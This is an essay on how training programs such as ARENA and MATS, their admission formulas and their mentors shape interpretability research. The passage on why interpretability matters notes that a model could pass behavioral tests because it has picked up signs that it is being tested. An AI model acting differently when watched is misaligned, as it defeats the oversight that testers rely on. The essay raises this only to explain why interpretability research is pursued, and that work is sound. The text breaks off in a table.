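# How training programs and newcomers' backgrounds shape interpretability research

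## How people enter interpretability research, and what it means to shape an agenda

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, mostly by examining the computations inside it. The field is young, and many of its researchers never studied it at a university. They came from programming, physics, neuroscience and other subjects, and learned the work through free online exercises, bootcamps of a few weeks and fellowships of a few months. These entry routes may influence which problems the field takes up. This is hard to show because the programs' organizers, funders and applicants often wanted similar research to begin with.

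### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a factor called a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The numbers that units pass on are called *activations*. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −4 that receives 2 and 1 computes 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 1, the total is −1 and it passes on 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

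Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of numerical weights. During training, a program adjusts these weights in small steps to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. The developer can look up every weight in the finished model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe their field's aim as understanding the computations behind a network's capabilities to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. They hope that progress will bring more assurance about how AI systems behave. That prospect attracts alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Behavioral tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, and a model could pass them because it has picked up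 signs that it is being tested. Someone who could read the model's internal computation might be able to tell whether its good behavior would carry over to other settings.

A *probe*, one of the standard tools, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs the model on a thousand labeled sentences, records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *a*, and fits a list of factors *v* and a constant *b* so that the score *v*·*a* + *b* is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the rest. If the score also sorts new sentences correctly, the information is present at that layer. The probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

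A *circuit* is a group of model components that together carry out an identifiable task. In a well-known example from the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied a car-detecting unit in a network that classifies photographs. They traced the weights backwards and found that this unit draws on others that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and that it favors windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In* also made three claims, all speculative at the time, which *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* summarizes: networks represent the world in features that researchers can study rigorously, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been using probes for years before a separate community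 formed around this program under the name mechanistic interpretability.

### From tutorial to first job

A newcomer, say a software engineer or a physics student, usually begins alone with online material. Early on, they typically program a small transformer, the network design behind current language models, and then try probing and a few other techniques on a small public model. Learning the basics takes a few weeks of full-time work. Some of the most widely used exercises come from ARENA, a London bootcamp that also puts them online for free. Those who attend in person spend about five weeks in a cohort of about 30. By the end, they can run experiments on a model's internals, but they usually have not produced any research of their own.

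Fellowships give newcomers a chance to do research. The best known is MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS (2026) advertised its autumn 2026 round as ten weeks in Berkeley or London, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The program now runs three rounds a year and invites technical people with no experience of machine learning. Applicants choose among tracks, each with a page that describes its research agenda and lists its mentors. Because candidates pick a kind of research before the program teaches them anything, any later claim that the program changed their interests has to account for that choice. Once admitted, a fellow joins a *stream*, the group of fellows and projects under one mentor or mentor team, and works toward a paper or a similar result.

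Other fellowships follow the same pattern with different sponsors. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs one that lasts four months. An unofficial copy of its program description, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, lists a computing budget of about $15,000 a month and reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. For those people, the fellowship also served as a long trial period. Other fellows find first jobs at different AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes or university groups, and a few start their own organizations. Many researchers skip some of these stages or arrive through a doctorate, but the sequence is regular enough to name. Here, *training pipeline* means the courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter a field.

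### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), the most recent careful count, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in McAleese's 2022 estimate. He listed the known organizations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His table assigns each organization to a single category. The ten organizations under interpretability have 122 staff out of a total of 645, which includes three groups that have since closed. By this count, a little under a fifth of the field works on interpretability.

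That share is rough because the table puts all 40 of the people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company does other safety research too. It also puts 30 people at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, although that company has a mechanistic interpretability team. The first error raises the share and the second lowers it, and they may not cancel out. The overall total is more likely to be too low than too high. Readers objected that the figures for both companies looked small. One pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the current figure might be short by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organizations and simplified his model of how they grow, which accounts for part of the rise.

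Any such count also depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers and organizations in the field often talk in ways that do not fit the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. McAleese's list largely follows whom people in the field consider members, so it can easily omit university researchers who study the insides of language models for scientific reasons and do not think of themselves as working on safety.

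The number of people going through research programs has grown large relative to the field, so any influence the programs have on what people work on would reach many people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports an estimate by Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs, that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026 alone. Even if McAleese counted only half of the researchers working at the time, that one year's fellows would outnumber them.

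### Steering a field or passing on its demand

A *research agenda* here means the questions a group of researchers considers worth working on and the methods it accepts for answering them. *Zoom In* supplied an agenda built on the question of which features and circuits a network contains. The accepted method was to find the images that most strongly activate a unit and to read the weights that connect it to other units.

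Suppose that half the graduates of some fellowship go on to publish about circuits. Perhaps the fellowship gave them the idea. Or it may have admitted people who already wanted to study circuits, in which case the pattern is a *selection effect*, caused by who was admitted and not by what they were taught. Or mentors may have offered circuit projects because the large labs were hiring for that work, in which case the same demand would have influenced these people even without the fellowship.

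The programs' own data are not enough to distinguish these cases. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, audited 17 AI safety talent programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. The programs that discuss what would have happened without them rely on what participants say. In a survey by MATS, one of the more open programs, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters infers that people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program exists mainly to speed people up, and that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Counting "possibly" is generous, however, and fewer than half of the alumni responded.

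Kidd's reply includes testimony from Jesse Hoogland, who helped found Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside a network during training. Hoogland thinks something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS sped it up by more than a year. Kidd offers this as evidence of what MATS achieved. If Hoogland is right, it is evidence that MATS brought the field to the same questions sooner.

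Several forces other than training could produce the same agenda. The most obvious is the example set by leading labs. *Zoom In* appeared in 2020 and MATS began in 2021, so the circuits agenda cannot have originated in MATS, though the program may well have helped it spread. Funders could also shape the agenda. Thomas-Walters estimates that they have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programs, and a funder who likes interpretability can pay for both the fellowship and the job that follows it. In that case, it may not be possible to cleanly separate the effect of the money from the effect of the teaching.

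Access to models and computing power also matters. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors were enough to train a language model, so universities could afford to do it. Training a leading model now costs far more, and the companies that build the strongest ones mostly keep the weights private. Researchers outside these companies who need to look inside a model will tend to choose questions they can answer using smaller, public models, whatever their courses recommended.

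The order of events helps somewhat to separate these explanations. If fellows' projects on sparse autoencoders (small networks that represent a model's activity as a few active features) multiplied only after the large labs had published on them, that suggests that the program followed the labs. The case that the program steered the agenda is stronger if the fellows' projects came first. Order alone is weak evidence, though, because a third party such as a funder may have prompted both.

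Natural experiments, in which one influence changes for reasons unrelated to the research, provide stronger evidence. For example, a mentor might fall ill after fellows have already joined the stream, or a funder might go bankrupt. If the fellows' topics then shift while the labs' interests and the available models stay the same, the loss of the mentor or funding is the likely cause.

The most practical option is to compare similar groups. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above a program's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the program. The scores are noisy enough to make this plausible. In one set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher assessed 60 junior colleagues in retrospect, and the two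 who turned out strongest had first struck the rater as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Several programs would have to pool their records because cohorts are small, with 12 to 16 people at LASR Labs in London, for instance.

Thomas-Walters wants to measure whether people work full-time in AI safety eighteen months later and whether they publish. To test influence on the research agenda, the design would also need to record what they publish about. It would have to account for rejected applicants too, since they can work through ARENA's exercises at home or join another fellowship with similar mentors. Comparing them with accepted applicants would then measure the effect of a place in one program but miss the effect of whatever the programs have in common, which could be larger.

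### The Ahmed study

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the fullest account of how AI safety's institutions shape what its members believe. In this qualitative study, they treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine what keeps it going. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and also examined 80,000 Hours, a career-advice site with roots in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

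A seminar announcement from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where the researchers worked, lists the four mechanisms they drew from this material: community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research itself, and prize competitions. Career advice influences quite directly which problems people choose. 80,000 Hours ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and for years it presented the risk of human extinction from AI as scoring well on all three. Its job board lists openings by cause. On the forums, people post research without peer review and build on one another's work within days or weeks. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities add urgency, which can affect practical decisions. Asked why MATS does not admit some of its best applicants by lottery, which would give an excellent comparison group, Kidd replied to the audit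 that only a few years probably remain before human-level AI and every cohort counts. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems that newcomers can work on, and prizes draw people to questions the sponsor has picked.

The study claims that these practices reinforce one another. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which it appeared, went further in a conversation with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. He interprets the study as showing a deliberate effort to change the course of science, with a recruitment funnel sustained by money. There is good evidence of such an effort, since the organizations describe their own purpose as building a field. There is weaker evidence that it changed what members believed or studied, because the team did not follow comparable people who never met the community. Ahmed noticed that members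 came from a small set of disciplines, chiefly computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics, so differences in who joined could explain much of the apparent effect.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed told Hendrix that the team had wondered during the research what the study would be worth if the whole community vanished a year later; by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. This suggests that no single funder was holding it together. The evidence is imperfect, since other philanthropies carried on and ChatGPT came out in the same month, bringing the subject to a very large audience.

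It is also unclear how uniform the community's beliefs are. The interview project *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts open-ended questions between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided on fundamentals than an outsider might expect. Even so, mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that excited them most, and several listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the movement's mistakes. The sample was small and selected partly for ease of access. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* similarly reports that alignment researchers doubted that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well, yet predicted their colleagues' opinions of those agendas very accurately. This suggests that researchers can know what their community favors, and work within it, without being convinced that it has chosen well.

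The Ahmed study has two further limits as evidence here. First, its editors set out to collect critical work about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and they had contributors review one another's papers in a deliberately supportive way. The study's broader judgments therefore need some care, but there is little reason to doubt that the forums, forecasts and prizes exist and work roughly as described. Second, the study covers AI safety as a whole and pays no special attention to interpretability. In a separate project, members of the same team interviewed alignment researchers about their daily work. That project comes closer to the choice of research problems, but its findings were still preliminary when Ahmed spoke about it at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

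## Admission: who gets a place

A fellowship can influence a field through whom it admits, even if its mentors never change a fellow's mind. If its selectors prefer fast programmers, the field will gain more people who like problems that fast programmers can solve. This effect is smaller if the people it turns away find another way into the field.

MATS has become much harder to get into. It admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment by someone in the program. MATS now warns applicants that it selects only about 4–7% of them. With so few places, small differences in what the selectors reward can noticeably change a cohort's makeup.

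### How mentors chose in winter 2023–24

In the winter of 2023–24, mentors did most of the choosing. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. MATS first picked the mentors and divided the places it could afford among them, and each mentor then set the standard for their own stream. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

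For mentors who ran experiments, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming ability. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. This comparison is imperfect because MATS could pay for only enough tests to cover 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors chose who would take the test after reading the applications. Not every mentor gave the scores much weight. Two mentors accepted a disproportionate share of the lower-scoring fellows, and one of them rejected a perfect scorer and a near-perfect one. That mentor said in a later survey that the applicants should have had more programming experience.

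Mentors also set their own questions, some of which took far longer than a coding test. David Dalrymple asked for applicants' favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what applicants could find out about a trained model's training data if they could give the model any input but could not look inside it. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked for about ten hours of research, sixteen at most, on a small open problem in the field.

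Nanda admitted 30 people who did well on his task to an online training phase of about five weeks. They watched live research sessions, heard lectures and discussed papers, then spent two weeks on a research project in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the fellowship, mainly on the strength of that project. Ha (2025) announced a similar arrangement for summer 2026 in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, with about 32 places in the online phase and about eight in the twelve-week program that followed.

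Applicants need to know how to load a model, record its activations and run a few experiments if they are to spend ten useful hours on its internals. Free online exercises teach these skills, so the task favors people who have already done some. By the time Nanda's fellows arrive, they have chosen mechanistic interpretability, practiced it and outdone other applicants at it, so their later papers on it may largely reflect selection.

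### A central score in summer 2026

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. The most detailed account is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a public website, dated May 10, 2026. It almost certainly uses MATS's internal records, since it covers individual applicants' test scores, mentors' ratings of their fellows and replies to an alumni survey. It also gives the same cohort size as MATS, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. One of its 31 parts, *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, refers to a file named CLAUDE.md, which is where users of Anthropic's coding agent usually keep their instructions to it. Most likely, someone at MATS, or working for it, had an AI agent do much of the work. This might also explain why the commentary contradicts the tables in several places, where the tables are more reliable.

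According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the analysis, 2,203 people applied. An AI model screened out about a tenth of them for falling clearly short of a minimum standard and scored the rest against written rubrics. Most of the 804 people who went on to apply to particular streams were chosen by score. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of the original applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

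Most applicants chose the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models and includes most of the interpretability streams. Its score came from this formula:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

The research mark also depended on how close an applicant's experience was to the work of the streams they had in mind. The system left the mark unchanged for direct experience, multiplied it by 0.85 for adjacent experience, and multiplied it by 0.60 for distant experience. These numbers come only from the unsigned analysis, since MATS's official pages describe similar stages for later rounds but give no formula.

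Two invented applicants, marked out of 10, show how much the multiplier can matter. A physicist scores 9 for research, 4 for machine learning, 5 for software, 9 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The technical mark is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 9 = 5.3, and the total without the multiplier is 0.50 × 9 + 0.35 × 5.3 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.41. An engineer with direct experience scores 6 for research, 8 for machine learning, 8 for software, 5 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. This gives a technical mark of 7.4 and a total of 6.64, also without the multiplier.

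So the physicist starts out ahead. But if the grader classes the physicist's research as distant, the 9 drops to 5.4, the total falls to 5.61 and the engineer leads by a full point. If the grader classes it as adjacent, the physicist gets 6.73 and stays just ahead. Their order depends on a single judgment about how closely physics research resembles research on AI models.

Mathematics has little weight in this formula. One extra mark for mathematics adds 0.07 to the total, compared with 0.105 for software and 0.175 for machine learning. MATS chose the weights by judgment, without fitting them to data.

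### Interpretability mentors prefer mathematicians

Mentors decided the next step. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares the applicants' marks with the mentors' rankings for different kinds of research. For each kind, the analyst fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a ranking change with one mark while the others stay the same. The table gives the coefficients, where zero means the mark made no difference and a negative value means higher marks went with worse odds.

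| Kind of stream | Research | Machine learning | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The coefficient of 1.16 means that an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics, a typical gap between applicants, had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. The same difference in software skill raised the odds by only 9%. Streams on AI control, which study how to use AI systems safely even if they might misbehave, came closer to the usual picture of a field that wants engineers. Their coefficient for mathematics is slightly positive, although the commentary on this table claims that they strongly penalized it.

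The interpretability figures are based on few successes. Mentors in the eight interpretability streams ranked 41 of their 604 applicants, and only 325 had a full set of marks. The analyst gives no margins of error and leaves out Nanda's stream because it selects separately. The true coefficient for mathematics could be a good deal lower than 1.16, but the gap between the mathematics and software coefficients is wide enough that mathematics probably mattered more to mentors. One reason may be that nearly all the applicants who got this far could program reasonably well, so mentors could choose on other grounds.

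The central score therefore favored rather different people from those the interpretability mentors wanted. A strong mathematician with little machine learning experience could fail the first stage and never reach the mentors most likely to want them. *Are the composite weights right?* fitted the weights to mentors' rankings across the whole empirical track. The weight on mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and the weight on machine learning fell from 0.175 to zero. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the old ones, so MATS may not have lost many good mathematicians because of the formula.

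The same exercise found no better multipliers for adjacent and distant experience than the formula's, which suggests that mentors discounted unfamiliar backgrounds about as heavily as the formula did. If so, removing the multipliers would let more outsiders reach the mentors, but not many more would get a place.

A few weeks of research in front of mentors can evidently rescue an applicant whom the central score would have turned away. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of Nanda's trainees through the central process. Nine passed the scoring stage, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors also ranked eight of the 14 who failed, almost the same proportion. Nanda probably did much of this ranking, but other mentors use his research sprint too. According to MATS's page for Arthur Conmy, an interpretability mentor, he plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda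 cannot take.

### What the coding test predicts

In the three rounds before summer 2026, MATS gave most applicants the same standard coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with who got in and with how mentors rated the fellows. The test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a randomly picked successful applicant outscored a randomly picked unsuccessful one, so it would be 0.5 for a worthless test and 1 for a perfect one.

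Fellows' scores on the coding test did not predict their mentors' ratings. The three correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The analyst calls this finding robust and advises MATS to drop the test or give it less weight.

That advice goes beyond the evidence, because mentors could only rate people who had been admitted. Suppose coding and research judgment each account for half of how well a fellow does, and a program admits anyone whose two marks add up to at least 12. Three people who just make it might have marks of 9 and 3, 6 and 6, and 3 and 9. All three will do equally well, so among them coding skill has no relation to performance, even though it accounts for half of it. The weak coder got in because of strong research judgment. The test is meant to screen out weak coders who lack such a strength, but the ratings don't include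 them.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out this problem for a similar comparison with a take-home test. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors marked fellows on four qualities, but the four marks mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. With nearly 200 fellows across the three rounds, it is fair to conclude that better coders did not get noticeably better ratings once they were in. It is still unknown whether the test keeps out people who would have struggled. MATS seems to have kept some version of the test, since it tells applicants to the empirical track for the winter 2027 round to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours if they get far enough.

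The rest of the application does not predict the ratings very well either. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application data explains 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds. These figures are probably too high, since a model with several inputs and only 55 to 67 fellows will fit some of the noise.

Noisy selection is bad for applicants, but it suits the regression discontinuity design described earlier. The central score's cutoff is a poor basis for that comparison because applicants who barely passed it almost never got a place. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced in the ordinary way. A better comparison would be between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list, since at least one mentor had wanted each of them.

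### Are the newcomers engineers?

The admission records only partly support the idea that most newcomers to interpretability are software engineers, which could explain the field's habits.

ARENA, a London bootcamp, says its earlier cohorts leaned toward mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. In summer 2026, 26 people, chosen from 571 applicants, finished the course. Twelve of them had or were pursuing doctorates, and only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. On arrival, one was employed as a software engineer, eight were doctoral students, and another eight already worked in AI safety or had come from a fellowship or independent research. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. This is one small cohort, and ARENA gives no figures for the share of engineers in earlier ones, so it is unclear whether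 this is the start of a trend.

Almost half of the MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 were students. Rocket and colleagues report that 28% had or were pursuing a doctorate, 30% had reached the master's level and 38% had a bachelor's degree or were still in college. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, while the share at the bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. Its commentary describes the opposite trend, perhaps because the doctoral share for summer 2026 is only 8%. However, the summer 2026 percentages add up to just 75%, so they leave out a quarter of the applicants.

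A cohort with this many students and academics is hard to describe as a group of career programmers. However, degrees do not show what people studied, and someone with a computer science doctorate may be an excellent engineer.

The stronger case for the engineering label is that applicants from any background usually have to show they can do engineering work before they get in. When ARENA judges technical ability, it looks most for Python programming skill, which it tests before the interview. MATS seeks people "whose primary tool is ML engineering" for its empirical track, although its post about whom the program suits says that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics and other analytical fields. Conmy puts particular weight on fast execution, because it is easier to steer a fellow toward good questions than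 to teach someone from scratch to work quickly.

Selectors also favor people who are already close to the field. ARENA wants participants who are likely to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises through a few channels that such people follow, including the 80,000 Hours job board. Six of ARENA's 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up before the course began. At MATS in summer 2026, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted mentors' rankings better than any other type of reference. Many newcomers have therefore had time to absorb the field's ideas about which questions matter before a program begins, which limits how much changing the curriculum could do. Graduates' choices of topic are also a poor guide to what outsiders with the same technical skills would have chosen to study.

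### Coding agents and what programs test

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code largely on their own, can now do much of what a coding test measures. One might therefore expect training programs to test less for programming and more for judgment about which experiments to run.

MATS has broadened its admissions tests beyond programming. Its central test in winter 2023–24 covered only general programming. In summer 2026, about 400 applicants also took a test of research taste, roughly the ability to choose good questions and experiments. The winter 2027 assessments cover both research taste and technical implementation. For the empirical track, MATS now wants applicants to have a solid understanding of Python "with and without AI coding tools". According to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the taste test improved predictions of mentors' rankings a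 little more than the coding test did, although either improvement could be due to chance.

Coding agents may not be the reason for the change, since MATS already named research taste as one of the three qualities it selected for in winter 2023–24, and Nanda's ten-hour task tested it then. The programs also still select for programming skill. ARENA, for example, ran a coding test in the spring of 2026.

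MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of an application unless a test or form allows it, and may disqualify anyone who breaks this rule. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants whose writing it checked in summer 2026. Mentors ranked 5% of the applicants whose answer about their research priorities looked AI-written, and nearly 10% of those whose answer looked human. Such detectors make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to polish their English, and weaker applicants may have relied on AI more.

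If good prose and working code become easy to produce, selectors have reason to rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as references from people they know and several weeks of research observed by a mentor. The observed research could help an unknown mathematician, but references would mostly help people the field already knows.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

In December 2024, John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher who had been a MATS mentor, published the essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. He largely takes for granted that most of the field works on problems that are easy to make progress on and neglects those that could decide whether humanity survives advanced AI, and he tries to explain how this came about. His main explanation is that selection favors people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things.

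Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, fresh from a computer science program at a mid-tier university. Both get into MATS or a similar program, or receive a small grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Alice learns a lot about why her problem is hard, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob produces some modest but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays and funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that he has made progress on something, but they find it very hard to tell whether it matters. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most of those who remain will be working on problems where progress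 was easy.

The sorting in this story happens after Alice and Bob have been admitted, but a similar pressure could begin earlier. An applicant with ten hours to show progress on an open problem would be wise to pick one that yields something in that time.

Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc rather than have Alice persist, since she was right that she was making no progress. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them when others don't. The 2026 admission data are mixed on such people's chances. Interpretability mentors' preference for mathematics should help them, but those whose research the grader considers too far from AI would get less credit for it.

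One reply starts from Wentworth's concession that the easy problems might be the right ones. Under the Alice and Bob model, people gather around tractable work whether or not it is valuable, so their doing so is no evidence that the field has gone wrong. Scientists also often reach a hard problem by way of easier ones, which give them better tools and a clearer idea of what they are looking for. A critic therefore has to argue about the problems themselves to show that interpretability researchers are working on the wrong ones.

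MATS also selects which fellows get to continue. In winter 2023–24, fellows could apply for an extension of several months, and acceptance depended partly on a written research plan. Graders gave up to 20 points for the danger the plan addressed, 40 for the argument that the work would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. Someone in Alice's position could do well on the first two without any results. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for such work, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who asked it. About seven in ten succeeded in each case, so selection at this stage was fairly lenient. Rocket and colleagues do not break the outcomes down by topic, so we can't tell whether fellows working on harder problems dropped out more often, which we would need to know to test Wentworth's model.

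MATS distinguishes Connectors, who link theory and experiment to open up new lines of research, from Iterators, who advance existing lines through quick experiments. According to the staff comment on its rising bar, MATS has placed mostly Iterators, and the proportion of strong Connectors seems to have fallen over time. The number of strong Connectors has generally risen, however, because the program has grown and looks for variety when it chooses mentors. This increase answers Wentworth if a few dozen capable people could make progress on the hard problems. But the falling proportion is a real concern if newcomers mostly take up whatever the people around them are doing.

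MATS's reasons for being so selective only partly answer Wentworth's worry. Rocket and colleagues expect most of the program's impact to come from a small number of exceptional fellows. They would also rather turn away a strong participant than admit a weak one, because mentors have little time and most of them would otherwise spend it on their own research. These two positions fit together well if mentors can recognize exceptional people from their applications, but the weak link between applications and later ratings suggests that they often cannot. If so, a rule for avoiding weak fellows will also exclude some of the people MATS most wants, and those with distant backgrounds are especially likely to be excluded.

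## Mentors: which questions are on offer

MATS picks its mentors first, and they then select fellows for their own projects. Anyone who wants to work on a question that no mentor is offering that round therefore has to go elsewhere or change plans. As a result, the choice of mentors largely determines how many fellows will spend the next three months on interpretability.

There are so many applicants that their interests barely limit this choice. In summer 2026, interpretability streams ranked so few of their applicants that MATS could have doubled the places in those streams and still filled them.

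### How MATS picks mentors and divides the places

Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS starts with mentors mainly because it considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. It also has a financial reason, since the number of fellows depends on how much money MATS raises, which depends partly on how much funders like that round's mentors. Funders can therefore influence the research topics without seeing any fellow's project.

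For winter 2023–24, MATS asked six questions about each potential mentor:

- How much would the person's research agenda reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI?
- What did trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- How much would MATS learn by backing it, especially if the field turned out to need a new approach?
- How much experience did the person have in research and mentoring?
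- What would they do with their time otherwise?
- How would supporting them and their fellows affect the ideas and people in the wider field?

Rocket, Gil and colleagues give nearly the same list for summer 2023, without the question about experts.

The last question reflects a worry about the program's size relative to the field. MATS had about 60 fellows in a cohort and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. It thought that backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition of the AI safety research field".

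The summer 2026 cohort was twice as large, with 120 fellows, but the field has grown too. In an undated comment, Kidd estimates that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so a cohort of that size would equal 3–6% of the field. It would equal a fifth of the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Kidd's figure probably includes many people in policy and operations, so the share for technical research may lie between these estimates. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so the effects of its choices accumulate quickly.

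After selecting its mentors for winter 2023–24, MATS gave each place to the mentor it thought would make the best use of one more fellow. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a newer mentor might get a first fellow before an experienced one got an eighth. This rule concentrates fellows on the topics of established researchers, but limits how far any one of them can dominate a cohort.

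### How much say fellows have

Mentors differ in how much they control their fellows' research. Rocket and colleagues found that about a quarter of the summer 2023 fellows they surveyed had "total creative control" over their research direction, another quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere in between. The following winter, mentors most often shaped their fellows' research without dictating it.

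MATS's stream descriptions for summer 2026 show the same range. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, chooses a project with each fellow based on its own research goals and the fellow's preferences. The largest stream is a coalition of mentors in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects in the first week. Fellows can also pitch their own. Fellows try out some of the projects for about a week and submit their preferences. The person who pitched a project is normally its main mentor.

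Through that pitch session, the laboratories' interests directly shape the fellows' work. A fellow may choose freely among thirty projects and still end up on a question that someone at Anthropic wanted answered. Even "total creative control" usually means freedom within an area, since the fellow applied to a particular mentor, who chose the fellow with certain work in mind.

### Interpretability's share since 2023

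Interpretability's share of MATS has risen and fallen sharply. The available figures count different things, so they do not form a single series.

| Cohort | Unit | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks | 52%, including 37% mechanistic |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows | 44% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Applicants to be mentors | 28% |
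| Winter 2024–25 | Accepted mentors | 18% |
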